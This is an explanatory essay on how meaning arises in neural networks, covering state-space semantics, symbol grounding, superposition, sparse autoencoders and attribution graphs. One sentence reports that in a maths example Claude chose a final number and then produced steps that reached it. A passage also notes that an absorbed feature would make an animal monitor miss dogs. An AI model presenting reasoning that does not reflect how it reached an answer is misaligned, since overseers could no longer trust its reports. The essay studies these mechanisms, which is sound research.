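On the relational view, concepts can be more than relations. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) distinguishes structuralists who think that only structures exist from those who accept that individual things exist but define them by their positions in a structure. A network's vectors exist as individual things, so the relational view needs only the second, weaker position.

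### Similarity from a table of counts

Suppose we count how often each of four words appears near "drink", "cup", "drive" and "buy" in a collection of text. The counts here are invented.

| | drink | cup | drive | buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| coffee | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| car | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| van | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Each row is a vector, and cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two vectors are. To calculate it, we multiply the two rows entry by entry, add the results, and divide by the product of the rows' lengths. A row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and every row here has length 10. The cosine similarity of tea and coffee is therefore (63 + 21 + 1 + 3) / 100 = 0.88. Cars and vans also score 0.88, but no drink scores more than 0.40 with a vehicle.

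A program could do this with a code number in place of every word and still separate the drinks from the vehicles, because the calculation uses only relations between words. Words that occur in many of the same contexts can still differ in meaning, as "hot" and "cold" do. Longer contexts and more words help distinguish them, and language models, which learn their vectors by predicting text, can take whole passages into account.

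### Churchland's state-space semantics

The philosopher Paul Churchland applied the relational idea to activation patterns in a theory called state-space semantics. If each unit's activation is a coordinate, a pattern over 50 units is a point in a 50-dimensional space. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) describes concepts as points, regions or trajectories in such a space.

Churchland's favourite example is a network that has learned to recognise faces. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes how male and female faces come to occupy two large regions, with ambiguous faces near the border. If the training photographs are a fair sample of the population, the arrangement becomes a fairly accurate map of how faces in that population vary.

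The theory has some support from psychology. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) note that it explains why people largely agree about which things are similar, why they identify a word faster just after seeing a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others. It explains each of these effects by the points being close together.

State-space semantics goes further than the coding claim that a pattern of activation carries meaning. It holds that a pattern has its meaning only because of where the other patterns lie. On this view, rotating all the patterns together in activation space leaves their meanings unchanged, because it preserves every distance between them even though it changes the activation of nearly every unit.

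### Holism and the meaning of the axes

Jerry Fodor and the philosopher Ernie Lepore attacked the theory in 1992. They objected mainly that it leads to holism, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. What someone means by "dog" would then depend partly on what they mean by "lightbulb". Since no two people have exactly the same thoughts, no two people would share any concept. Fodor and Lepore thought this would make communication, language learning and psychological explanation impossible.

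Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, reject the reply that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. They argue that nobody can say what makes two concepts similar without already knowing what the axes of the space mean. In Churchland's illustration of face space, one axis might be the width of the nose. If we replace it with the weight of the face's owner, different faces become neighbours. So the axes need meanings, which cannot come from their positions in the same space. The meanings could come from positions in another space, but its axes would need meanings too.

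Churchland could say that an axis means redness because red things cause activity along it. Fodor and Lepore do not object to this explanation, but they ask why it should not apply to every concept. If red things can give the redness axis its meaning, dogs can presumably give "dog" its meaning, and positions in the space are not needed to explain what concepts mean.

They also deny that similarity could explain meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is quite similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is in a coma. A landscape with a tiger in it can look very similar to one without a tiger, but a mind has to distinguish them.

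Churchland has a reasonable answer to the tiger example. He measures distances between a network's internal patterns, and training can move two patterns apart even if their inputs look alike. The Nixon example is harder for him to answer. The region for "dead" can have a sharp boundary, so it need not include every nearby pattern, but the distances do not determine where that boundary goes.

### The colour networks

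Laakso and Cottrell set out to show that two spaces can be compared without interpreting their axes. They measured the distance between every pair of points in each network's space, then calculated how well the two lists of distances correlated.

For example, suppose one network has two hidden units and another has three.

| Input | Two-unit network | Three-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
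| Yellow | (0.3, 0) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.1) |
| Blue | (0, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.9) |

In the two-unit network, red is 0.3 from yellow and 0.4 from blue, and yellow is 0.5 from blue. In the three-unit network, the corresponding distances are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Each is double, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even though the networks have different numbers of axes and no axis in one needs to match an axis in the other.

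The experiment used 627 colour samples, which gives 196,251 pairwise distances per network. The networks learned to sort the samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Laakso and Cottrell gave them four different input codes, which they compare to the sense organs of different species. Three codes recorded how much light a sample reflected at 12 wavelengths, either as 12 decimals, as 96 binary digits, or as bumps of activity across groups of five units. The fourth was the three digits of the sample's number in a list.

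Five networks, each with three hidden units, learned from each code, starting from different random weights. Hidden-layer correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same input code and above 0.8 across the three codes based on light.

A second experiment used networks with one to ten hidden units. Those with one or two units failed to learn the task. Those with three to ten, trained on the same code, had a mean correlation of about 0.93 with each other. For the code based on light, the correlation between the hidden layers and the inputs was only 0.23, so copying the input alone does not explain why the networks were similar. Training had rearranged the colours, as the answer about the tiger requires.

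The evidence about different "species" is weaker than it looks. Before any training, the distances between samples were almost the same in the decimal and bump codes, and those in the binary code correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the list number was a really different code. Networks that used it agreed somewhat less with the others in the first experiment, and in the second the correlation was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low correlation to shorter training, and they may be right. But the list was sorted by colour, so a sample's number gives some indication of whether it is red but not of which reds it resembles. A network given only that number cannot be expected to arrange the reds as the others do.

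### Similar brains or similar meanings

Churchland called the result a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. It does refute the claim that spaces with different axes cannot be compared. Fodor and Lepore reply that they had asked how people with different beliefs can share a concept, whereas the experiment shows how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states.

Their example is two people's concepts of Nebraska. One person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and the other has never heard of Guadalajara. The colour networks had no such differences, because they all learned the same five categories from the same samples. The philosopher Calvo Garzón raised a similar problem about grandmothers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People know such different things about their own grandmothers that their patterns for the concept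 may be far apart.

Such a disagreement would barely change the correlation. If two networks agreed about every colour except one, only 626 of the 196,251 distances, or about 0.3%, would differ. That is good for communication in general, but it means the correlation measures how similar two whole systems are and is only weak evidence that they share a particular concept.

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, defends part of Churchland's theory but changes the role of the distances. He argues that Fodor and Lepore treat each hidden unit as a separate dimension of meaning, whereas the vehicles of content are clusters of points, which can be the same in networks with different numbers of units. On his account, a cluster represents a property that its samples share and that helps explain why the network's outputs are correct.

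On Shea's account, two networks can both represent red even if red lies closer to purple in one than in the other, so it avoids the problem of holism. But the account gives up the relational claim about content, because relations between points only identify the vehicles, while the samples and the task determine what the vehicles mean.

By 2007, Churchland instead wanted an account of sameness of meaning that did not rely on causal relations to the environment. In 1998 he had held, in a passage that Shea quotes, that a point's content depends both on those relations and on its position among other points. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, he admits that Laakso and Cottrell had relied on causal relations. To compare the distance from red to blue in two networks, they had to know which point in each network represented red, and they knew this from the sample that had caused it. The philosopher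 Evan Tiffany had complained that this looked like cheating.

Churchland claims that the labels are unnecessary. He imagines two networks that sort faces into four families, where each network has one typical point per family. There are only 24 ways to match the four unlabelled points in one network with the four in the other. We can try them all, compare the six distances between points in each network, and keep the matching that fits best. If the four points form an irregular shape, the best fit should be the right one.

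### Translation without a dictionary

Similar matching works on a much larger scale. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample et al., 2018) matched the word vectors of different languages without a dictionary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang et al., 2025) did something similar for whole passages of text. An embedding model turns a passage into a vector, and different models give the same passage quite different vectors. The researchers trained a translator between two models' vectors without information about which vectors came from the same passage.

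The translator's output must look like typical vectors from the target model. A vector translated to the target model and back must return to where it started, and passages whose vectors were close together must stay close together. In the best cases, translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct ones, and the method matched more than 8,000 shuffled passages without a mistake. Translation worked less well to and from a model trained on both pictures and text.

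This supports Churchland's claim that relations alone can be enough to match one system with another. It also partly answers the objection about Nebraska, because these models had different training data, and so different "beliefs", but their spaces were still similar enough to match. The objection that no two systems have exactly the same concept remains, but it seems less damaging if the differences are too small to prevent translation.

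The work builds on the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), who proposed that models converge on the same representation of the reality behind their data as they improve. They compared vision models with language models using pictures and captions. For each item, they checked whether its nearest neighbours in one model were also its nearest neighbours in the other. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, although the highest scores were only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflected strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

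A 2026 reanalysis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić favours a weaker hypothesis. They found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent agreement about overall arrangement disappeared. Separately trained models of text and images still agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are.

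Similar relations can also have different causes. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, introduced a comparison much like Laakso and Cottrell's to neuroscience, where researchers often do not know which unit of a model corresponds to which part of a brain recording. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that using it can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. If every animal in a set of photographs stands on grass and every vehicle on tarmac, a system that responds to shape and one that responds only to the colour of the ground could both separate the animals from the vehicles. The distances between their representations of the photographs would be similar, but it would be odd to say that the two systems had the same concept of an animal.

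### Boiling water and 100 °C

These comparisons cover a whole space or the neighbours of each point, but the relational claim also includes relations between distant concepts, such as boiling water and 100 °C. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether the arrangement of language models' vectors reflects such relations.

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. They made a vector for each concept by averaging the model's activations on texts about it and subtracting the average for other texts. They did this for 18 water words, including "ice", "slush" and "steam", and for each degree from −20 to 110 °C. The texts about water contained no numerical temperatures, and the texts about temperatures contained none of the water words.

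They then calculated "moves", the differences between two vectors in the same group. The move from icy to boiling water has a counterpart, the move from 1 °C to 100 °C. If two moves between water words point in similar directions, do their counterparts between temperatures also point in similar directions? With 49 moves on each side, the rank correlation was 0.62. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the average was 0.31, and only 5% of shuffles exceeded 0.41. (The shuffled average is above zero because two moves that share an endpoint tend to be alike under any labelling.)

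The match comes from the similar arrangements within the two groups, not from one shared direction for "warmer". A water move and its counterpart pointed in almost unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07.

Cowley and colleagues found the same kind of match for three common metaphors: arguments as wars, ideas as food and importance as size. All the training texts used the words literally, so "attack" always meant an armed assault. Yet "attack", "defend" and "surrender" were arranged similarly to "criticise", "justify" and "concede". The results for temperature and the metaphors held up in two much larger models.

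Only two of ten pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, passed the test. In one layer of Gemma, the result for ideas and food was no longer significant once the researchers removed a single pair that had failed a check of whether adding a concept's vector to the model's activations makes the model write about that concept. The Celsius vectors often did badly on this check too, so some may be poor representations of their temperatures. Cowley and colleagues also say they have not shown that the models use these arrangements. The experiment is still good evidence that a concept's position reflects more than its close neighbours. But a correlation is not enough to establish whether a concept's relations to distant concepts are part of its meaning or only a useful by-product of learning it.

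### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that relations between representations can never be enough to give them meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads to more Chinese words, so the learner never reaches anything but symbols. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He proposed connecting some basic symbols to the senses and building the others from them. A person who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

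Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each will say, but it has never seen anything they talk about. It then cuts the cable and takes one person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other person writes that an angry bear is approaching and asks how to make a weapon from sticks. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what the words refer to.

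This prediction about what a system can do after learning from text has not held up, because current language models give sensible answers to such requests. The octopus learned only from two people's conversations, whereas language models learn from text in which many people describe bears, sticks and weapons in detail. Many models now also learn from images. But Bender and Koller's argument about reference does not depend on the prediction. On their view, the octopus could give perfect advice about bears without referring to them.

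In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) deny that meaning requires reference. They argue that the important part of meaning is conceptual role, which a model could learn from text. This is convincing for "and" and for words like "unicorn" that have nothing to refer to, but less so for "bear", because most people would expect a theory of what "bear" means to include the animals it refers to.

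Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest instead that models may get reference from the people who wrote their training text. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community that used it for them. A model's words might refer for the same reason. If so, the octopus's "bear" would refer to bears because its history connects it to them through the islanders, not because of its relations to other words.

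A mathematical description of the network also does not explain why a state has one content and not another. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) state this limit of their own account in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, where they work out how an interpretation of a network's vectors would carry through its calculations. They assign a property to each position in a vector and follow how each step keeps, replaces or combines these properties.

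### Whether structure alone can fix reference

The table of word counts shows how relations can fail to settle what words stand for. The six similarities are:

- tea and coffee, 0.88; car and van, 0.88
- tea and van, 0.40; coffee and car, 0.40
- coffee and van, 0.36
- tea and car, 0.28

Suppose we have these numbers without the words and try to work out which point is which by Churchland's method. Of the 24 possible labellings, two fit perfectly. One is correct, and the other swaps tea with car and coffee with van. From the similarities we can tell that there are two pairs of similar things, but not which pair people drink. The same problem arises with Hinton's English and Italian families.

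More data can solve this problem. If we add milk, there are three drinks and only two vehicles, so the swap no longer works. Real language is full of such irregularities, which is presumably why Jha and colleagues could match two models without a dictionary. Cowley and colleagues found a match between war and argument, which shows that some symmetry survives even in a large vocabulary, though only approximately.

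Putnam's permutation argument raises a difficulty that more data cannot remove. Putnam starts with the ordinary interpretation of a language, then shuffles the things in the world and adjusts every word to match. The simplest shuffle swaps two things, such as tea and the Moon.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tea" | Tea | The Moon |
| "The Moon" | The Moon | Tea |
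| "is a drink" | Tea, coffee, milk and so on | The Moon, coffee, milk and so on |
| "orbits the Earth" | The Moon and satellites | Tea and satellites |

"Tea is a drink" is true on both interpretations. On the shuffled one, where "tea" refers to the Moon, it means that the Moon belongs to a group consisting of the Moon, coffee, milk and so on. "Tea orbits the Earth" is false on both, because the Moon does not belong to the group that contains tea and satellites. Every other sentence also has the same truth value on both interpretations, as long as we also adjust relations such as "is hotter than". The text itself is unchanged, so every co-occurrence count, every inference and every distance in a network trained on it stays the same. The mathematician Max Newman made the related point in 1928 that a structure can be mapped onto any collection with enough things in it, if we are free to choose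 the relations between them.

Relational structure alone therefore cannot determine what representations refer to. The argument is valid, and it applies to a trillion words as well as to four. To explain reference, defenders of the relational view must add something other than relations between representations.

The philosopher David Lewis proposed also judging interpretations by their naturalness, meaning whether the things they group together have something in common. Tea, coffee and milk do, while the Moon, coffee and milk do not, so the ordinary interpretation is a better candidate. Shea needs a similar restriction. Without it, a cluster of red samples could just as well represent the property of being either red, blue, green or yellow, since red samples have that property too. He excludes it because it plays no part in causal laws. Naturalness rules out the interpretation with the Moon,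 but it would not have prevented the swap in the table, because drinks and vehicles are both natural groups.

Causal connections would deal with both cases, since tea caused people to write "tea" and the Moon did not. Putnam objected that saying this only adds another sentence to the language, and we can reinterpret the word "causes" like any other. Lewis and others replied that the connection itself fixes reference, whether or not anybody describes it. This seems right, since a thermometer responds to temperature without having a word for causation.

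If causes are necessary, we again face Fodor and Lepore's question of why causes alone shouldn't determine meaning. The table suggests that relations can extend reference from a few things a system has encountered to many it has not. Once we know that one of the points is tea, only one labelling fits, and we can identify coffee, cars and vans without any contact with them. Similarly, the description "a horse with stripes" lets someone who has never seen a zebra refer to zebras.

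Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested a similar idea in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They gave language models trained only on text a few examples of direction words paired with positions on a grid, or colour names paired with numerical colour codes, then asked for words that were not among the examples. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, often answered correctly. Because it might have memorised colour codes from the web, they also rotated the whole space, which changed every code but kept the relations between colours. The model still did much better than when they assigned the codes at random. Numbers on a grid are only a stand-in for the world, but the model had learned enough about how colours relate to each other to place many of them from a few fixed points.

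## The feature view: meaning in directions that can be recovered from a network

Rotating a network's whole activation space changes what nearly every unit does but preserves the distances between patterns, so single units matter little on the relational view. Most interpretability researchers have also stopped looking for meaning in single units, but they still look for it in components. They assume that an activation pattern is a sum of parts, that each part has its own meaning, and that the parts are directions in the space, which need not line up with any unit. If they are right, components do have meaning, contrary to the slogan that meaning lies in the connections and not in the components.

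### Features as directions

The usual name for this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it as

*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*a*ₘ

where *h* is the activation pattern and *m* is the number of features. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being about dogs. The number *z*₁ is how strongly the first feature is present, and the vector *a*₁ is its direction, which stays the same whatever else is present. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). (A plain sum like this loses word order, which tensor product representations can record.)

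*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) separates two claims in the hypothesis. The first is that activation patterns consist of features whose meanings do not depend on which other features are active. Fodor and Pylyshyn required much the same of words when they said that "brown" means the same in "brown cow" as elsewhere. The second claim is that each feature is a direction. Elhage and colleagues expect this because units add up weighted inputs, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step.

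They admit that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counted, "cat plus car" would be a feature, and it seems more like a mixture of two. If only properties that people understand counted, a network could never discover a new one. They settle on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, and concede that this is slightly circular. ("Neuron" in this literature means a unit in an artificial network.)

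The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", though the pattern is less general than this example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors got 75% of such analogies right on an early test but under 30% on a larger one.

### Three features in two dimensions

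Single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A neuron in an image network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs like these are called "polysemantic".

The leading explanation is feature superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose two units have to store three features. Only two directions can be at right angles in a plane, so the network spaces three directions 120 degrees apart:

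- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer reads out a feature by multiplying the activation pattern by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A cut-off then sets negative readouts to zero.

| Active features | Activation pattern | Readouts for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
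| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the cut-off removes all the interference. When two are active, the next layer can still recover both, at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and none can be recovered.

The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. If three features are each active 1% of the time, independently of one another, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, 57% do. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also states that without high sparsity, interference cancels out any gain. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues found that coarse coding has a similar limit when several dots are close together.

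The example also shows why a neuron can respond to unrelated things. A neuron's axis is also a direction in the plane. If it lies halfway between A and B, the neuron's activation is 0.5 for either feature, even if the two are unrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general explanation that the architecture fixes the axes, training determines the feature directions, and the two need not match.

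To test whether training finds such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature produces a readout of about 0.31 for each neighbour. The cut-off does not remove this readout unless the network first subtracts a constant of about that size. Networks with no cut-off never stored more features than they had dimensions.

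These were toy networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the results apply to real ones. Garg and colleagues have since worked out how many neurons are needed in principle. If *k* features out of *m* are active at once, the number grows roughly as *k*² times the logarithm of *m*. Going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the number of neurons needed, but doubling the number of features active at once roughly quadruples it. *k* is squared because the next layer is required to read each feature with a simple weighted sum. With a more complicated decoder, the number of neurons would grow only in proportion to *k*.

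Their proof also shows that "the direction of a feature" is ambiguous. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to the pattern and "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). These directions overlap, but taking the dot product with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and taking it with (0, 1.25) gives 0 for "cat" and 1 for "happy". So each feature has one direction for writing it and another for reading it, and the two can differ considerably.

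Neurons can become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts the right word with certainty in a quarter of cases and splits its probability evenly among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, although nothing is in superposition. This was one reason they stopped trying to build networks whose neurons each respond to a single feature and began to look for features in ordinary networks.

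### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network trained on the activation patterns of the first. Its encoder turns a pattern *h* into a long list of feature activations *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Each is a weighted sum of the entries of *h* plus a constant, with negative values set to zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the pattern as

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

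where *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are the learned directions, known together as the dictionary, and *b* is a constant vector. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained theirs to minimise the average of this loss:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises total feature activation, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction prevents training from reducing the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

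The penalty is necessary because there are usually infinitely many ways to write a pattern as a sum of so many directions. With the three directions at 120 degrees, for example, the pattern (1, 0) equals A alone, but it also equals 1.5 × A + 0.5 × B + 0.5 × C. With *λ* = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the first sum and 0.25 for the second, so training favors the sparse one.

The penalty also makes autoencoders underestimate how active features are. An activation of 0.95 for A leaves a squared error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.095, for a total of 0.0975, which is slightly lower than the total for the exact answer. Later designs avoid this, for instance by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

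Mathematicians have stronger methods for this kind of problem, but Bricken and colleagues chose a weak one, partly because a stronger one might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on 8 billion activation patterns from a language model with one layer and 512 neurons. They studied one autoencoder, with 4,096 features, in detail. They argued that the typical feature was interpretable and that several features were causal units that matched no single neuron. They took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

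Templeton and colleagues scaled this up the next year to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and an average of fewer than 300 were active on each token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. When the researchers amplified this feature, the model's responses kept returning to the bridge.

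To check what the feature responds to, the researchers had another model rate about a thousand passages that activated it. The strongest activations nearly all involved the bridge, but weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is therefore accurate for the strongest activations but too narrow for the weaker ones. They also chose this feature because it was easy to interpret, so it is weak evidence about the average feature.

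### Attribution graphs and two green features

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs, which partly trace the steps a model takes from a question to an answer. A list of active features does not show these steps. To build a graph, the researchers first train a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that imitates what parts of the network compute instead of rebuilding a pattern. Each active feature becomes a node in the graph. The value of a link between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. Given the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a graph might show a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature supports the answer "Austin".

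In one result from *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, as summarised in a reader's comment under it, Claude writes poetry by first choosing the word that will end a line and then composing a line that leads to it. In a mathematical example, it chose a final number and then produced steps that reached it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind, later replicated and extended the method.

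A graph is a hypothesis that researchers test by changing a feature and observing the output, but even a successful test can mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes an example that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024. Suppose one unit in a network tracks a concept but doesn't affect the output, while a second unit is normally at 0 but would affect the output if its value changed. The two units' values are (1, 0) when the concept is present and (0, 0) when it is absent. A researcher who copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the first pattern to the second gets (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because the second unit is no longer at 0, so the diagonal looks like the network's direction for the concept, although the network never uses that route by itself.

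The May 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* shows how much a feature's connections can add to its label. When a model was asked the colour of grass, it activated two features that both seemed to mean "green", as they responded to similar text and favoured similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The two differed in the later features they fed. The first fed features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The second fed features for writing the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the code for green.

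The researchers then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, one feature affected the answer to a given question, and they asked a language model to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, the model scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it saw only the text that activated each feature, which is the usual basis for labelling features. Adding the later features improved the score to 0.381. The researchers call this preliminary, and they chose the groups to be confusing.

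This brings the feature view closer to the relational view but doesn't settle the argument between them. A doctor may need to see a drug's effects to identify it, but that doesn't mean the drug consists of its effects. Similarly, someone who thinks a feature's content comes from what activates it can say that the connections were only evidence about which of two contents it had. That position is harder to maintain here, because the features respond to nearly the same text and differ mainly in what they lead to.

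### Directions a model can report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic and published in July 2026, uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which starts from a word instead of a pattern. For each word in the vocabulary, the method measures how small changes to an activation pattern would affect the model's tendency to say that word, immediately or later, and averages the effect over a thousand texts. This gives one direction per word at each layer.

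In one experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the sentence, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither appeared in the output. In another, they told the model to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the pattern with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model said "Rugby".

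Some effect like this was expected, since the lens is defined by its effects on what the model says. In a stronger test, the researchers split the model's whole vector for a concept into the part that a few lens directions could account for and the remainder. The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance (roughly, its squared size). Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. The 5% effect disappeared when the researchers stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the lens directions.

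So "the vector for soccer" contains parts that do different things, and most of it has almost no effect on whether the model can report that it is thinking of soccer. The lens covers only single-token concepts, and the researchers call it an approximation. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and adds that the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

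### Splitting and absorption

In sparse autoencoders, a larger dictionary often divides one feature of a smaller dictionary into several, which is known as feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and the method doesn't determine which size is right. Williams and colleagues reply that this is a defect only if a network has one true set of features. Another reply is that near-duplicate features may have different functions, as the two green features suggest.

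Feature absorption is more troublesome, and it happens because the training loss penalizes total activation. Suppose a network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and whatever is special about dogs as (0, 1). Text about dogs then gives (1, 1), and text about other animals gives (1, 0). A dictionary with those two directions rebuilds the dog pattern with two activations of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary whose dog feature points along the diagonal rebuilds it with one activation of about 1.41. Training therefore favors the second dictionary, in which the "animal" feature is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. Anyone using that feature to monitor for animals would miss the dogs, even though the network represents them as animals.

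Researchers have proposed dictionaries with several nested sizes, and others in which a specific feature can be active only if the corresponding general feature is active. Both designs organise features by generality, but they build in an assumption about how concepts are arranged.

Researchers can check a dictionary against the true features only with artificial data. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept 20 features active at a time recovered 98.4% of the known features, but one that kept 50 active recovered only 23.4%. Nobody knows how many features an autoencoder should keep active when it is applied to a language model.

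### The part left unexplained

Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in Claude's activations unexplained. Enlarging the dictionary of features helped less than its size suggests. In the largest dictionary, only about 12 million of the 34 million features activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

When researchers test a feature, they can leave the network's original pattern in place and add only the change in that feature's activation, multiplied by its direction. This preserves the part of the pattern that the autoencoder doesn't explain, which they would discard if they used its reconstruction instead. Some graphs also include this unexplained part, the error, as a separate node, which at least shows how much of an answer depends on it.

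These results don't show what the unexplained 35% does. It could be mostly noise, or it could include something essential. Variance is a poor guide to importance, since in the soccer experiment 6–7% of a vector mattered far more for one purpose than the other 93%.

The part that is explained is also open to question. In several settings that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, autoencoders got similar interpretability scores on trained networks and on networks with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so those scores cannot show that a feature reflects learning. Changing a feature and predicting the effect gives better evidence, despite the trap with the diagonal.

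### Months on a circle

Some features need more than one dimension. Lee and colleagues report that Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. A circle suits the months because January follows December. If January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1), then "three months later" is a quarter turn from any starting month.

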